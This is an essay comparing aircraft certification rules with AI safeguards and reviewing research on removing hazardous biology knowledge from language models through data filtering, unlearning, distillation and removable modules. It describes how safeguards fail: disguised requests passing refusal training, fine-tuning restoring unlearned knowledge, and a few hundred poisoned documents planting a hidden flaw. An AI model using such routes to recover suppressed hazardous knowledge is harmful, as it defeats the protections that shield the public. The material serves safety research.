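Any metal airframe that flies long enough will crack, and the rules for aircraft structures account for this. The rules for aircraft software are stricter, and treat a function that nobody asked for as a defect even if it is harmless. Anyone who says that AI models should be as free of faults as an aircraft therefore needs to specify whether they mean its structure or its software.

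### Retiring a part before it cracks

Metal under repeated load develops small cracks, which grow with each cycle until the part breaks under a load it once carried easily. Engineers call this fatigue. The older way to manage it is safe-life design. Engineers load a specimen repeatedly until it fails, divide the number of cycles it survived by a safety factor, and retire the part in service after that many cycles. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) still describes this method, with a basic factor of 3. If a specimen lasted 30,000 simulated flights, engineers would retire the part after about 10,000 flights.

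The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, showed that such a test can mislead badly. One Comet broke up near Elba in January 1954, killing 35 people, and another near Naples in April, killing 21. Neither had made more than about 1,300 flights, yet de Havilland had put a section of cabin through about 18,000 cycles of pressure. Investigators at Farnborough put a third Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it. A crack at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall made it burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those it had already made.

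De Havilland's specimen had lasted longer because the company had already used it for a strength test at twice the normal pressure. The overload had stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to fatigue, so the specimen no longer resembled the cabins in service. The FAA now expects manufacturers to show that a specimen represents the production part before they rely on the basic factor.

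### Assuming the part is already cracked

Safe-life design also assumes that the part was sound to begin with. In December 1969 a US Air Force F-111 with only about 100 flight hours lost its left wing over Nevada, killing both crew members. The steel fitting on which the wing pivoted had a forging flaw more than two centimetres long, which every inspection during manufacture had missed. Fatigue extended the flaw by less than half a millimetre before the fitting snapped, so no practical retirement age would have prevented the crash.

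The Air Force then chilled each F-111 to about −40 degrees, a temperature at which the steel is more brittle, and loaded its wings heavily. An aircraft that survived could not have a crack above a certain size, so engineers could calculate how long it was safe to fly before the next test. In 1974 the Air Force turned this reasoning into a design standard. This approach, called damage tolerance, required manufacturers to assume that critical parts had cracks in the worst places on the day of delivery, and to show that the aircraft would stay safe until someone found them.

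Airliner makers had meanwhile come to rely on redundancy, so that if one structural member broke, its neighbours would carry the load until someone found the break. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter lost half of its horizontal tail near Lusaka, Zambia, and all six people on board died. The tail had a back-up load path, but the inspections in use were not suited to finding the crack, and the back-up failed too.

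The US rewrote its rule for airliner structures, 14 CFR 25.571, the next year. The present version, *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, requires manufacturers to show that the aircraft will avoid catastrophic failure from "fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects, or accidental damage" throughout its life. An earlier version of the rule left out manufacturing defects, the cause of the F-111 accident. Both versions prohibit catastrophic failure but not cracks.

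Manufacturers can still use safe-life design as an exception, for parts where damage tolerance is impracticable. The FAA gives landing gear as an example. Landing gear uses very strong steel in which even a tiny crack can be fatal, so inspectors cannot count on finding one in time.

### How crack sizes determine an inspection schedule

To plan inspections, a manufacturer works out how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest size that inspectors can reliably find to the largest size the structure can survive. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a crack in a fuselage panel doubles in length every 2,000 flights, that inspectors find nine out of ten cracks once they reach 2 millimetres, and that a 64-millimetre crack would let the panel fail under the heaviest load it should ever meet. The time available is

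2,000 × log₂(64 ÷ 2) = 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 flights

Inspecting every 10,000 flights would be too infrequent, because inspectors might look just before the crack became detectable and not again until it was about to destroy the panel. Inspecting every 3,300 flights gives them at least three chances to find it. If each inspection has a one-in-ten chance of missing the crack, independently of the others, all three will miss it about once in a thousand times.

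The timing of the first inspection depends on how large a flaw the factory could have left. The FAA advises manufacturers to assume the largest probable flaw in structures without a dependable back-up. If that flaw is half a millimetre, the crack must double seven times to become critical, which takes 14,000 flights, and the manufacturer might schedule the first inspection at 7,000.

Slowing a crack's growth gains more time than improving the instruments that detect it. Finding cracks at 1 millimetre instead of 2 would gain one doubling in length, or 2,000 flights, and so would a panel that could survive a crack twice as long. Halving the growth rate would double the full 10,000 flights. Manufacturers therefore try to choose materials and stresses that make cracks grow slowly, and they measure the growth on test specimens.

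### Aloha Airlines 243 and the limits of inspection

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft and everyone else survived. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, many of them short and in salty air, though Boeing had designed it for 75,000.

Boeing had reinforced the fuselage so that a tear would stop after a short distance, but it had assumed a single crack in otherwise sound metal. On the Aloha aircraft, many small cracks had formed at neighbouring rivets along a joint where the glue had failed, and they linked up. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the airline's maintenance programme, which had missed the damage, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

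The FAA calls this condition widespread fatigue damage. Its guidance says that the cracks are usually too small at first for normal inspections to find reliably, and that any aircraft will develop the condition if it flies long enough without intervention. A change to 25.571 required manufacturers to ensure that it would not occur within the aircraft's design life (Federal Register, 1998). Manufacturers must now also set a maximum number of flights or hours for which the aircraft may operate, and support that limit with fatigue tests on a full-size structure. In December 2007 the FAA issued further rules on damage tolerance for repairs and alterations (Han and Zhang), because a patched fuselage differs from the one the manufacturer analysed.

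An airliner can enter service before its fatigue test is complete. Until the test ends, no aircraft of that type may make more than half as many flights as the test has simulated. If the test has simulated 20,000 flights, each aircraft is limited to 10,000, and the limit rises as the test continues.

Damage tolerance is the part of aviation practice most favourable to AI developers who leave a hazard in place and rely on guards. It accepts that flaws exist, and it allows a product to be used more as the evidence for it grows, much as a developer might give a model to a few customers before releasing it widely. But it works because engineers know roughly how fast a crack grows and can find it before it becomes dangerous. A jailbreak has no comparable growth rate and can go from unknown to public in an afternoon. Developers have no measurement that would warn them of one in the way a 2-millimetre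 crack warns an engineer. They can inspect a hosted model by monitoring how people use it, but they can't use the results to estimate how long they have before a failure.

### Failures in aircraft systems

A separate rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, covers equipment such as flight controls, electronics and hydraulics. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can comply. They list what each system does, work out what would happen if it failed, and classify each failure by the severity of its effects. More severe failures must be less likely.

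| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

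The figure of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all systems together to cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave one per billion flight hours for each. The FAA treats the number as an aid to engineering judgment and says that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

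A low probability of failure also does not make a design acceptable if a single failure would be catastrophic. Manufacturers must assume that any single component will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. This principle was long part of FAA guidance. The version of the rule in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations* requires only that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable". A revision in August 2024 added the ban on catastrophic single failures to the rule itself.

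Under the FAA's definition, several failures count as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. This would be a demanding test for AI safeguards. If the same disguised request gets past both refusal training and an output filter, an aviation engineer would count them as a single layer of protection, though a developer might describe them as two.

The FAA is also strict about failures that stay hidden until something else goes wrong, such as a failed back-up pump. Manufacturers must first eliminate these failures "to the extent practical", then limit how long any that remain can go unnoticed. One acceptable way is to keep the chance that the hidden failure is present below 1 in 1,000. If the other failure occurs once in a million hours, the two then coincide at most about once in a billion hours. The hierarchy of controls in occupational safety similarly puts removing a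 hazard ahead of managing it.

These rules assume that failures happen by chance. The FAA's definition of external events includes lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. Airlines and governments guard against sabotage in other ways, such as passenger screening and locked cockpit doors. The danger people most often cite from AI models is deliberate misuse. They want to apply the one-in-a-billion standard to it, but that standard was never meant for intentional acts.

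### Tracing code to requirements

Failure rates describe pumps and sensors better than they describe software, because software does not wear out. A mistake in a program recurs whenever the relevant conditions arise, and engineers can't test every combination of conditions in a complex system. Aviation regulators therefore govern how companies develop the software, through a standard called DO-178C, a 2011 revision of a 1992 standard.

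DO-178C requires more work when the consequences of failure are worse, from level E for software with no effect on safety to level A for software that could cause a catastrophe. At level A, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), engineers must trace every system requirement through more detailed requirements to lines of code and tests, and every line of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it is "extraneous", and an auditor will record it as a fault even if it works perfectly.

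Testing is one way to find extraneous code. Engineers write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. At level A they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a warning might sound if the aircraft is low and either its landing gear or its flaps are in the wrong position. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each one affects the outcome by itself.

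If some code never runs during these tests, engineers must find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may be dead, meaning that it remains by mistake and the program can never use it. Engineers must remove dead code. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that the 2011 revision broadened the category of dead code to "extraneous code, including dead code", so an unwanted function is a problem even if it can run.

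NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* recommends that engineers remove unused code where possible, after checking that no other process is using it. Unused code makes a program harder to understand and maintain, and increases the chance of unexpected behaviour. Engineers can usually do this check in software by searching for every place that calls a function, but nobody can yet search a language model's weights for everything that depends on a piece of knowledge.

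DO-178C is the closest rule in either industry to a requirement that AI models have no dangerous capabilities. But it excludes functions because nobody specified them, whether or not they are dangerous. An autopilot can fly an aircraft into the ground, and the standard allows this because an autopilot's purpose is to steer the aircraft.

### Deactivated code and refusal training

Airlines order the same aircraft with different equipment, so manufacturers often install one program with the unneeded options switched off. Unlike dead code, this "deactivated code" is there to meet a requirement, and DO-178C allows it to stay. If the code is not meant to run in any current version of the aircraft, engineers must show by analysis and testing that they have prevented, isolated or eliminated every way it could run by accident. If some versions do use it, engineers must also test it in those versions.

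A case from finance shows what can happen when a company does not meet this standard. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its servers but missed one. The new software reused a switch that had controlled a trading function the firm had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. On the server with the old program, the switch turned that function back on. It sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

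A capability suppressed by refusal training resembles deactivated code, since it remains in the product but the developer does not want it to operate. However, it would fail the DO-178C test for such code. Engineers can identify a deactivated function and the switch that disables it, and can list the routes by which the program might reach it. Refusal training provides no such switch, and nobody can list all the phrasings that might get past it. The standard also covers only accidental activation, and it is harder to prevent people from unlocking a capability on purpose.

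Developers who host their models can reasonably point out that the FAA judges equipment as installed on an aircraft, and that aviation accepts deactivated code if something outside that code keeps it isolated. A separate program that blocks requests about pathogens before they reach the model could in principle provide that isolation. The developer would still have to show that disguised requests can't get through, which is much harder than showing that a switch is off. This argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, because users can run them without the blocking program.

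The comparison leaves open whether a dangerous capability should count as deactivated code or dead code. If no customer needs it and no requirement calls for it, the developer would have to remove it under the rule for dead code. This assumes that everything else would still work without it, as is generally true in a conventional program.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles.

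MCAS was an intended function, because Boeing had specified it and the software met its requirements. Boeing first designed it to make small tail movements in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail about four times as far. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the airflow, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

This design passed the rule against catastrophic single failures because Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. A function with that rating can rely on a single sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without reproducing the sensor fault that would cause the movement.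 In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings at once, which the crews had to interpret while struggling to control the aircraft. A later congressional investigation found that Boeing knew the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

The FAA was poorly placed to catch the mistake. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and it had delegated much of the work on MCAS to Boeing. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not been fully aware of what MCAS did, partly because Boeing's documents described it in fragments. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled FAA officials about the change that let MCAS operate at low speeds. Those officials were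 responsible for pilot training requirements.

Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and the US grounding lasted about 20 months. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and pilots can always overpower it. Congress passed a law in 2020 to reform certification. Following that law, the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more weight on documenting failures and how long pilots take to respond to them.

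The FAA has a legitimate reason to delegate, since it could not employ enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft, and flying has become extremely safe under this arrangement. But the rule about single failures did not protect anyone once the company with the most to lose had rated the failure as less serious than it was. AI developers are in a similar position when they judge for themselves whether a new model's capabilities are dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards.

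### Machine learning in certified aircraft

A neural network does not fit DO-178C, because engineers cannot trace the value of a particular weight to a requirement. The standard expects them to account for each line of code, but a network's behaviour comes from the data and the training process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied this problem since 2018. According to Zietsman, one of its studies described the link between requirements and implementation in such systems as statistical rather than deterministic.

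EASA's alternative, "learning assurance", shifts the evidence from the code to the data and the training. In a study with the Swiss company Daedalean, EASA applied it to a network that finds a runway in camera images. The applicant first has to define the conditions in which the network will operate, such as the types of runway, distances, light and weather. The applicant then has to show that the training images cover those conditions, test the network on images it has not seen, and estimate how well its performance will hold up on new ones. The defined operating conditions and demonstrated error rates partly replace the code tracing used for conventional software.

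Progress on rules for AI in aviation has been gradual. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) lists EASA guidance from 2021 for systems that assist a person, a 2023 draft that added systems that share tasks with a person, and a plan to cover full autonomy in 2028. EASA has since proposed more formal guidance, and two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a joint standard (ARP6983 or ED-324). As of June 2026, EUROCAE's target date for it was December. The standard's first version focuses on networks that stop learning before they enter service, since a network that kept changing would no longer be the one the regulator approved.

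A neural network is easiest to certify when its correct answers are already written down. ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions, originally used a table of about 2 gigabytes that listed the right manoeuvre for each situation. Researchers trained small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes, and engineers can compare the networks with the table across the whole range of inputs. Zietsman points out that the result depends on the assumptions behind the table, including perfect sensors and limits on how other aircraft manoeuvre. If those are wrong, the drone may collide with something even though the network matches the table exactly.

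Zietsman accepts that DO-178C's requirements can't be transferred to AI models, but argues that they could apply to the written instructions that developers and companies give to AI systems. In his view, such a document should specify what counts as success, how someone will check it, and when the document expires. Automated raters found that none of 34 real documents specified when it would need review. This is weak evidence of a safety problem, because Zietsman designed the scoring scheme, as he acknowledges, and has not shown that low-scoring documents lead to more failures. He also concedes that even a complete document can't force a model to follow it.

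Aviation certification depends at every stage on a complete statement of what a system is for. The FAA's guidance tells developers to confirm that their requirements are "complete and correct". Engineers look for hazards by going through the list of functions, write tests from the requirements, and identify code as extraneous if it traces to no requirement. EASA can extend this approach to a neural network that finds runways because someone can specify what a runway is and the weather in which the network must find it. A general-purpose language model has no such specification, so an auditor would have no basis for calling its knowledge of virology extraneous.

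## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge from AI models

A drug maker can keep an impurity out of a medicine by controlling the starting materials, or remove it by purifying the finished product. Similarly, an AI developer can filter hazardous information out of the training data, or use unlearning to try to remove it from the trained model. Researchers have tested both approaches by comparing treated models with otherwise identical untreated ones. Hazardous knowledge has proved much harder to restore in filtered models than in unlearned ones, but a filtered model can still use hazardous information in the prompt.

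Many of the biology experiments measure knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, so that the answers would be related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 per cent, but the options give clues. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

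A low score on these tests means that a model lacks certain facts. It is weaker evidence about whether the model would help someone build a weapon, because building one also takes laboratory skill. None of the biology experiments measured such help directly.

### Filtering the training data

The collections of text that developers train on contain hundreds of millions of documents, and running a capable language model over every one of them would cost too much. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* therefore starts with a cheap check and uses a more careful one only where the first finds something:

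1. A language model goes through about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology and extracts key terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. It approves any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92 per cent of the total.
3. A classifier, a small network that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous.
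4. The program deletes the documents that score above a chosen threshold and keeps the others.

The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The stricter one skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word search had flagged, which was about 8 per cent of the main training data and 9 per cent of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. The milder one filtered the main data in the same way but used the classifier on the smaller collection, deleting only 5 per cent of it. To keep the share of scientific text about the same, the researchers replaced the deleted documents with others that the word search had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

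Every filter misses some hazardous documents and deletes some harmless ones, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a collection contained 1,000 hazardous documents, a filter with those rates would delete 980 of them along with about 1,250 harmless ones, and would leave 20 in place. A higher threshold would spare more harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

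### How well filtered models resist retraining

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens apiece. The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder test. On the ordinary multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 subjects outside biology, on common sense and on reading comprehension.

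The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on hazardous biology text for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models regained some knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it soon made circuit breaking ineffective. The Wikipedia result matters because people routinely fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes, and a safeguard gives little protection if such fine-tuning removes it.

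The significance of the first result depends on the attacker's resources. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors and used 300 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of each model's original training data. A well-funded group could do much more retraining. Even so, a model trained on thoroughly filtered data meets the earlier definition of absence almost automatically, because it never had the capability and would have to be taught it.

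Filtering did not help when the hazardous information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and asked each one twice, once alone and once with the summary of a research paper that contained the answer. When given the summary, filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking still answered badly. Combining the two methods gave the best overall protection, though no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

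The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. It had another AI model rewrite hazardous papers so that they were wrong, and added the rewritten papers to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

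### Anthropic's 33 per cent reduction

In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on the same number of documents after filtering. The filter targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported that filtering reduced accuracy on hazardous questions by 33 per cent in relative terms, with no significant loss on general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code.

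The unfiltered model scored 33.7 per cent and the filtered one 30.8 per cent, a difference of only 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure comes from measuring both scores against the 25 per cent that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model therefore kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. If each model guessed at random whenever it didn't have an answer, the unfiltered model answered about 12 per cent of the questions without guessing, and the filtered one about 8 per cent.

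Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable, because otherwise even a perfect filter would seem to leave most of the knowledge in place. The drop is also much larger than the reported error of 0.4 points on each score. But the unfiltered model scored so close to the guessing rate that the experiment can't show what filtering would do to a model that answers most of the questions correctly.

Chen and his colleagues also found that a filter can do well in tests but work poorly in practice. They compared several classifiers on documents that an AI model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, was the most accurate. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it only to check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained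 without filtering. Chen and colleagues think the artificial documents may have differed too much from real ones, and that brief instructions may not capture what makes a document harmful. They chose to use the smaller classifier alone. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge, but recommended doing so.

### Filtering individual tokens

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text, since a long article about farming may contain only one sentence about a pathogen. It can also leave some dangerous text behind. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents, although its developers meant to train it only on English.

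In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to address both problems by filtering individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not based on the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" could be about disease or computers. They then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. In one, the model still read them, but the training algorithm ignored its errors in predicting them. In the other, which worked better, they also replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

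For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than filtering documents. The largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and about as well as before in other subjects. Some of their answers to patients' questions were fluent but false, and others repeated the same word over and over.

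Rathi and Radford also express the effect in terms of training computation. An ordinary model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps widened as models grew, which is encouraging for filtering the data of much larger models. However, these figures are based on how well models predict medical text, so they don't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the missing knowledge.

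Medical knowledge was harder to restore by fine-tuning after filtering than after unlearning, and the gap grew with model size. Among the largest models, those trained with the medical tokens blanked out needed about 13 times as many tokens to regain normal performance as unlearned models did. But with either method, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training.

### Whether an ignorant model is harder to control

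Some readers of Casper's proposal worried that a model with no knowledge of weapons might not notice when someone was building one. Rathi and Radford tested a simple version of this worry by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The models trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused anything else. The models trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

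The token-filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. Rathi and Radford think the models were separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, but a model meant to discuss vaccines and refuse questions about enhancing viruses would need to make finer distinctions.

With offensive language, by contrast, developers may get a more polite chatbot by leaving some of it in the training data. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), trained models with about a billion weights on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. More 4chan text made the models more offensive before any correction, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of offensiveness, so a later correction could suppress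 it with less damage to their other abilities.

The two results are compatible if offensiveness and medicine differ as targets for filtering. Offensive text mostly uses words that also appear elsewhere in the training data, so filtering it out leaves a model able to produce it, but with fewer examples from which to learn what offensiveness is. Medicine has its own facts and terms, and a model can't use them correctly if they were never in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, also concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Li's findings are therefore a reason for caution about filtering out rudeness or dishonesty, but a much weaker objection to filtering out virology.

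### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Unlearning appeals to developers because it doesn't require them to train a new model from scratch. One of the most widely used methods is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which researchers introduced together with the WMDP benchmark. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns it into lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use. RMU adjusts the weights so that hazardous text produces useless activations and other text produces the same ones as before. It does this by minimising a penalty with two parts:

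penalty = ‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here h stands for the activations in the altered model and h₀ for those in the original. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards c·u, a vector in a random direction unrelated to the text's meaning. The second term, weighted by α, penalises any change in the activations for other text. Afterwards, the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology is close to chance.

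A model may give the same bad answers whether unlearning has erased its knowledge or only made it inaccessible. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried to tell these cases apart with the test described earlier, retraining models on some of the removed facts to see whether the others came back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), they reported recovering 88 per cent of the accuracy that models had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

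Later experiments support this conclusion. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. In an experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a small model treated with RMU regained its knowledge of biology in 50 steps of retraining, while a model that had never seen the biology articles took 325 to 350 steps to learn it. If RMU had erased the knowledge, the two models should have needed about the same number of steps.

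Knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and then gave it ordinary further training. Its score on WMDP-Bio rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated data had the same effect. A model can't learn virology from text that doesn't mention it, so this recovery is some of the clearest evidence that the knowledge was still in the model.

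*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Fazl Barez and colleagues, warns that unlearning may also interfere with a model's other safety features, which would make it a poor last step before release. Unlearning may still be useful for a model that a company hosts, since outsiders can't change the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking made it harder for models to use hazardous information from the prompt, while filtering did not. But on the evidence so far, unlearning works more like refusal training than like purifying a drug, because the dangerous knowledge remains in the model.

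### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers first applied an unlearning method to a model, then trained a new model with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learned only from the old one's outputs, so knowledge that no longer appeared in those outputs had little chance of being passed on.

They tested this by removing Korean from one set of models and multiplication and division from another. The copies behaved like the unlearned models they imitated but relearned the missing skill substantially more slowly. The researchers compared the copies with models trained from scratch without the unwanted material, which represent the best result unlearning could achieve.

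Distillation therefore seems to remove at least some of the knowledge that unlearning only hides. However, the evidence comes from small models. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the largest had about 500 million weights, and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps. Distillation also requires training a second model, which gives up much of the saving that made unlearning attractive. A developer that already distils its large models into smaller ones for sale could use that same step to remove the knowledge.

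### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A model's knowledge of a subject is normally spread across weights that the model also uses for other things. Several groups have tried to train models so that hazardous knowledge collects in one part of the network, which the developer can then delete.

Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. They set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and sort the training text into three groups. Text that is clearly about the subject changes only the weights in the reserved part. Some of the text that is clearly about something else trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, so that the model learns to work without it. All remaining text trains the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

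This method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change that part too. Shilov's team measured this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted knowledge. They left about 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, all of which the model would have learned from if they had used a filter instead. After they deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens.

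In a second experiment, Shilov's team removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model was about as hard to retrain in biology as one whose training data contained no articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, and it kept more of its knowledge of the last three subjects. It needed about 5 per cent more computation to match an ordinary model's general performance. That would be a modest expense in a small experiment but a substantial one for a company whose largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The models had at most 254 million weights, and the team calls the results a proof of concept. The researchers also expect that their models, like those trained on filtered data, could use hazardous information supplied in a prompt.

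*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a single network with a separate module for each sensitive subject, and the developer chooses which modules to switch on for which users. One training run produced a model that behaved roughly like five models trained separately on differently filtered data. This could make filtering more commercially acceptable, since a developer could enable the virology module for a vaccine laboratory but not for a school.

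These methods have to be in place from the start of training, but Jin and colleagues developed one that works on a finished model if it has a "mixture-of-experts" design, as many large models now do. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Jin's team added new experts and continued training, letting hazardous text change only the new experts and general text change only the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to remove hazardous knowledge that remained.

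Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 percentage points and changed its score on a broad test of general knowledge by less than 3 points. After the same ordinary training that had undone RMU, the treated model's score on the hazardous questions rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. Of the ten methods compared, this was the only one whose effect largely survived. But ordinary training is a weaker test than a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge. The increase of about 10 points also suggests that some of the knowledge had remained in the old experts or was easy to relearn.

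With removable modules or experts, the developer can keep the complete model for authorised users, much as registered patients can still get thalidomide. But the developer then has to keep the complete model secure, because anyone who stole it would have everything removed from the public version.

### Larger models and what companies disclose

The language models in the filtering experiments with published methods had at most 6.9 billion weights, while the largest commercial models have hundreds of times as many. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the effect of filtering at that size as an unresolved question. Rathi and Radford found a trend that suggests filtering removes more knowledge from larger models. But larger models also learn more from each example, so the few documents that a filter misses may be enough to teach them the dangerous knowledge.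 Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can give a model a hidden flaw, whatever its size. Those documents were designed to have an effect, unlike a stray virology paper, but Shilov and colleagues take such findings to mean that larger models need more accurate filters.

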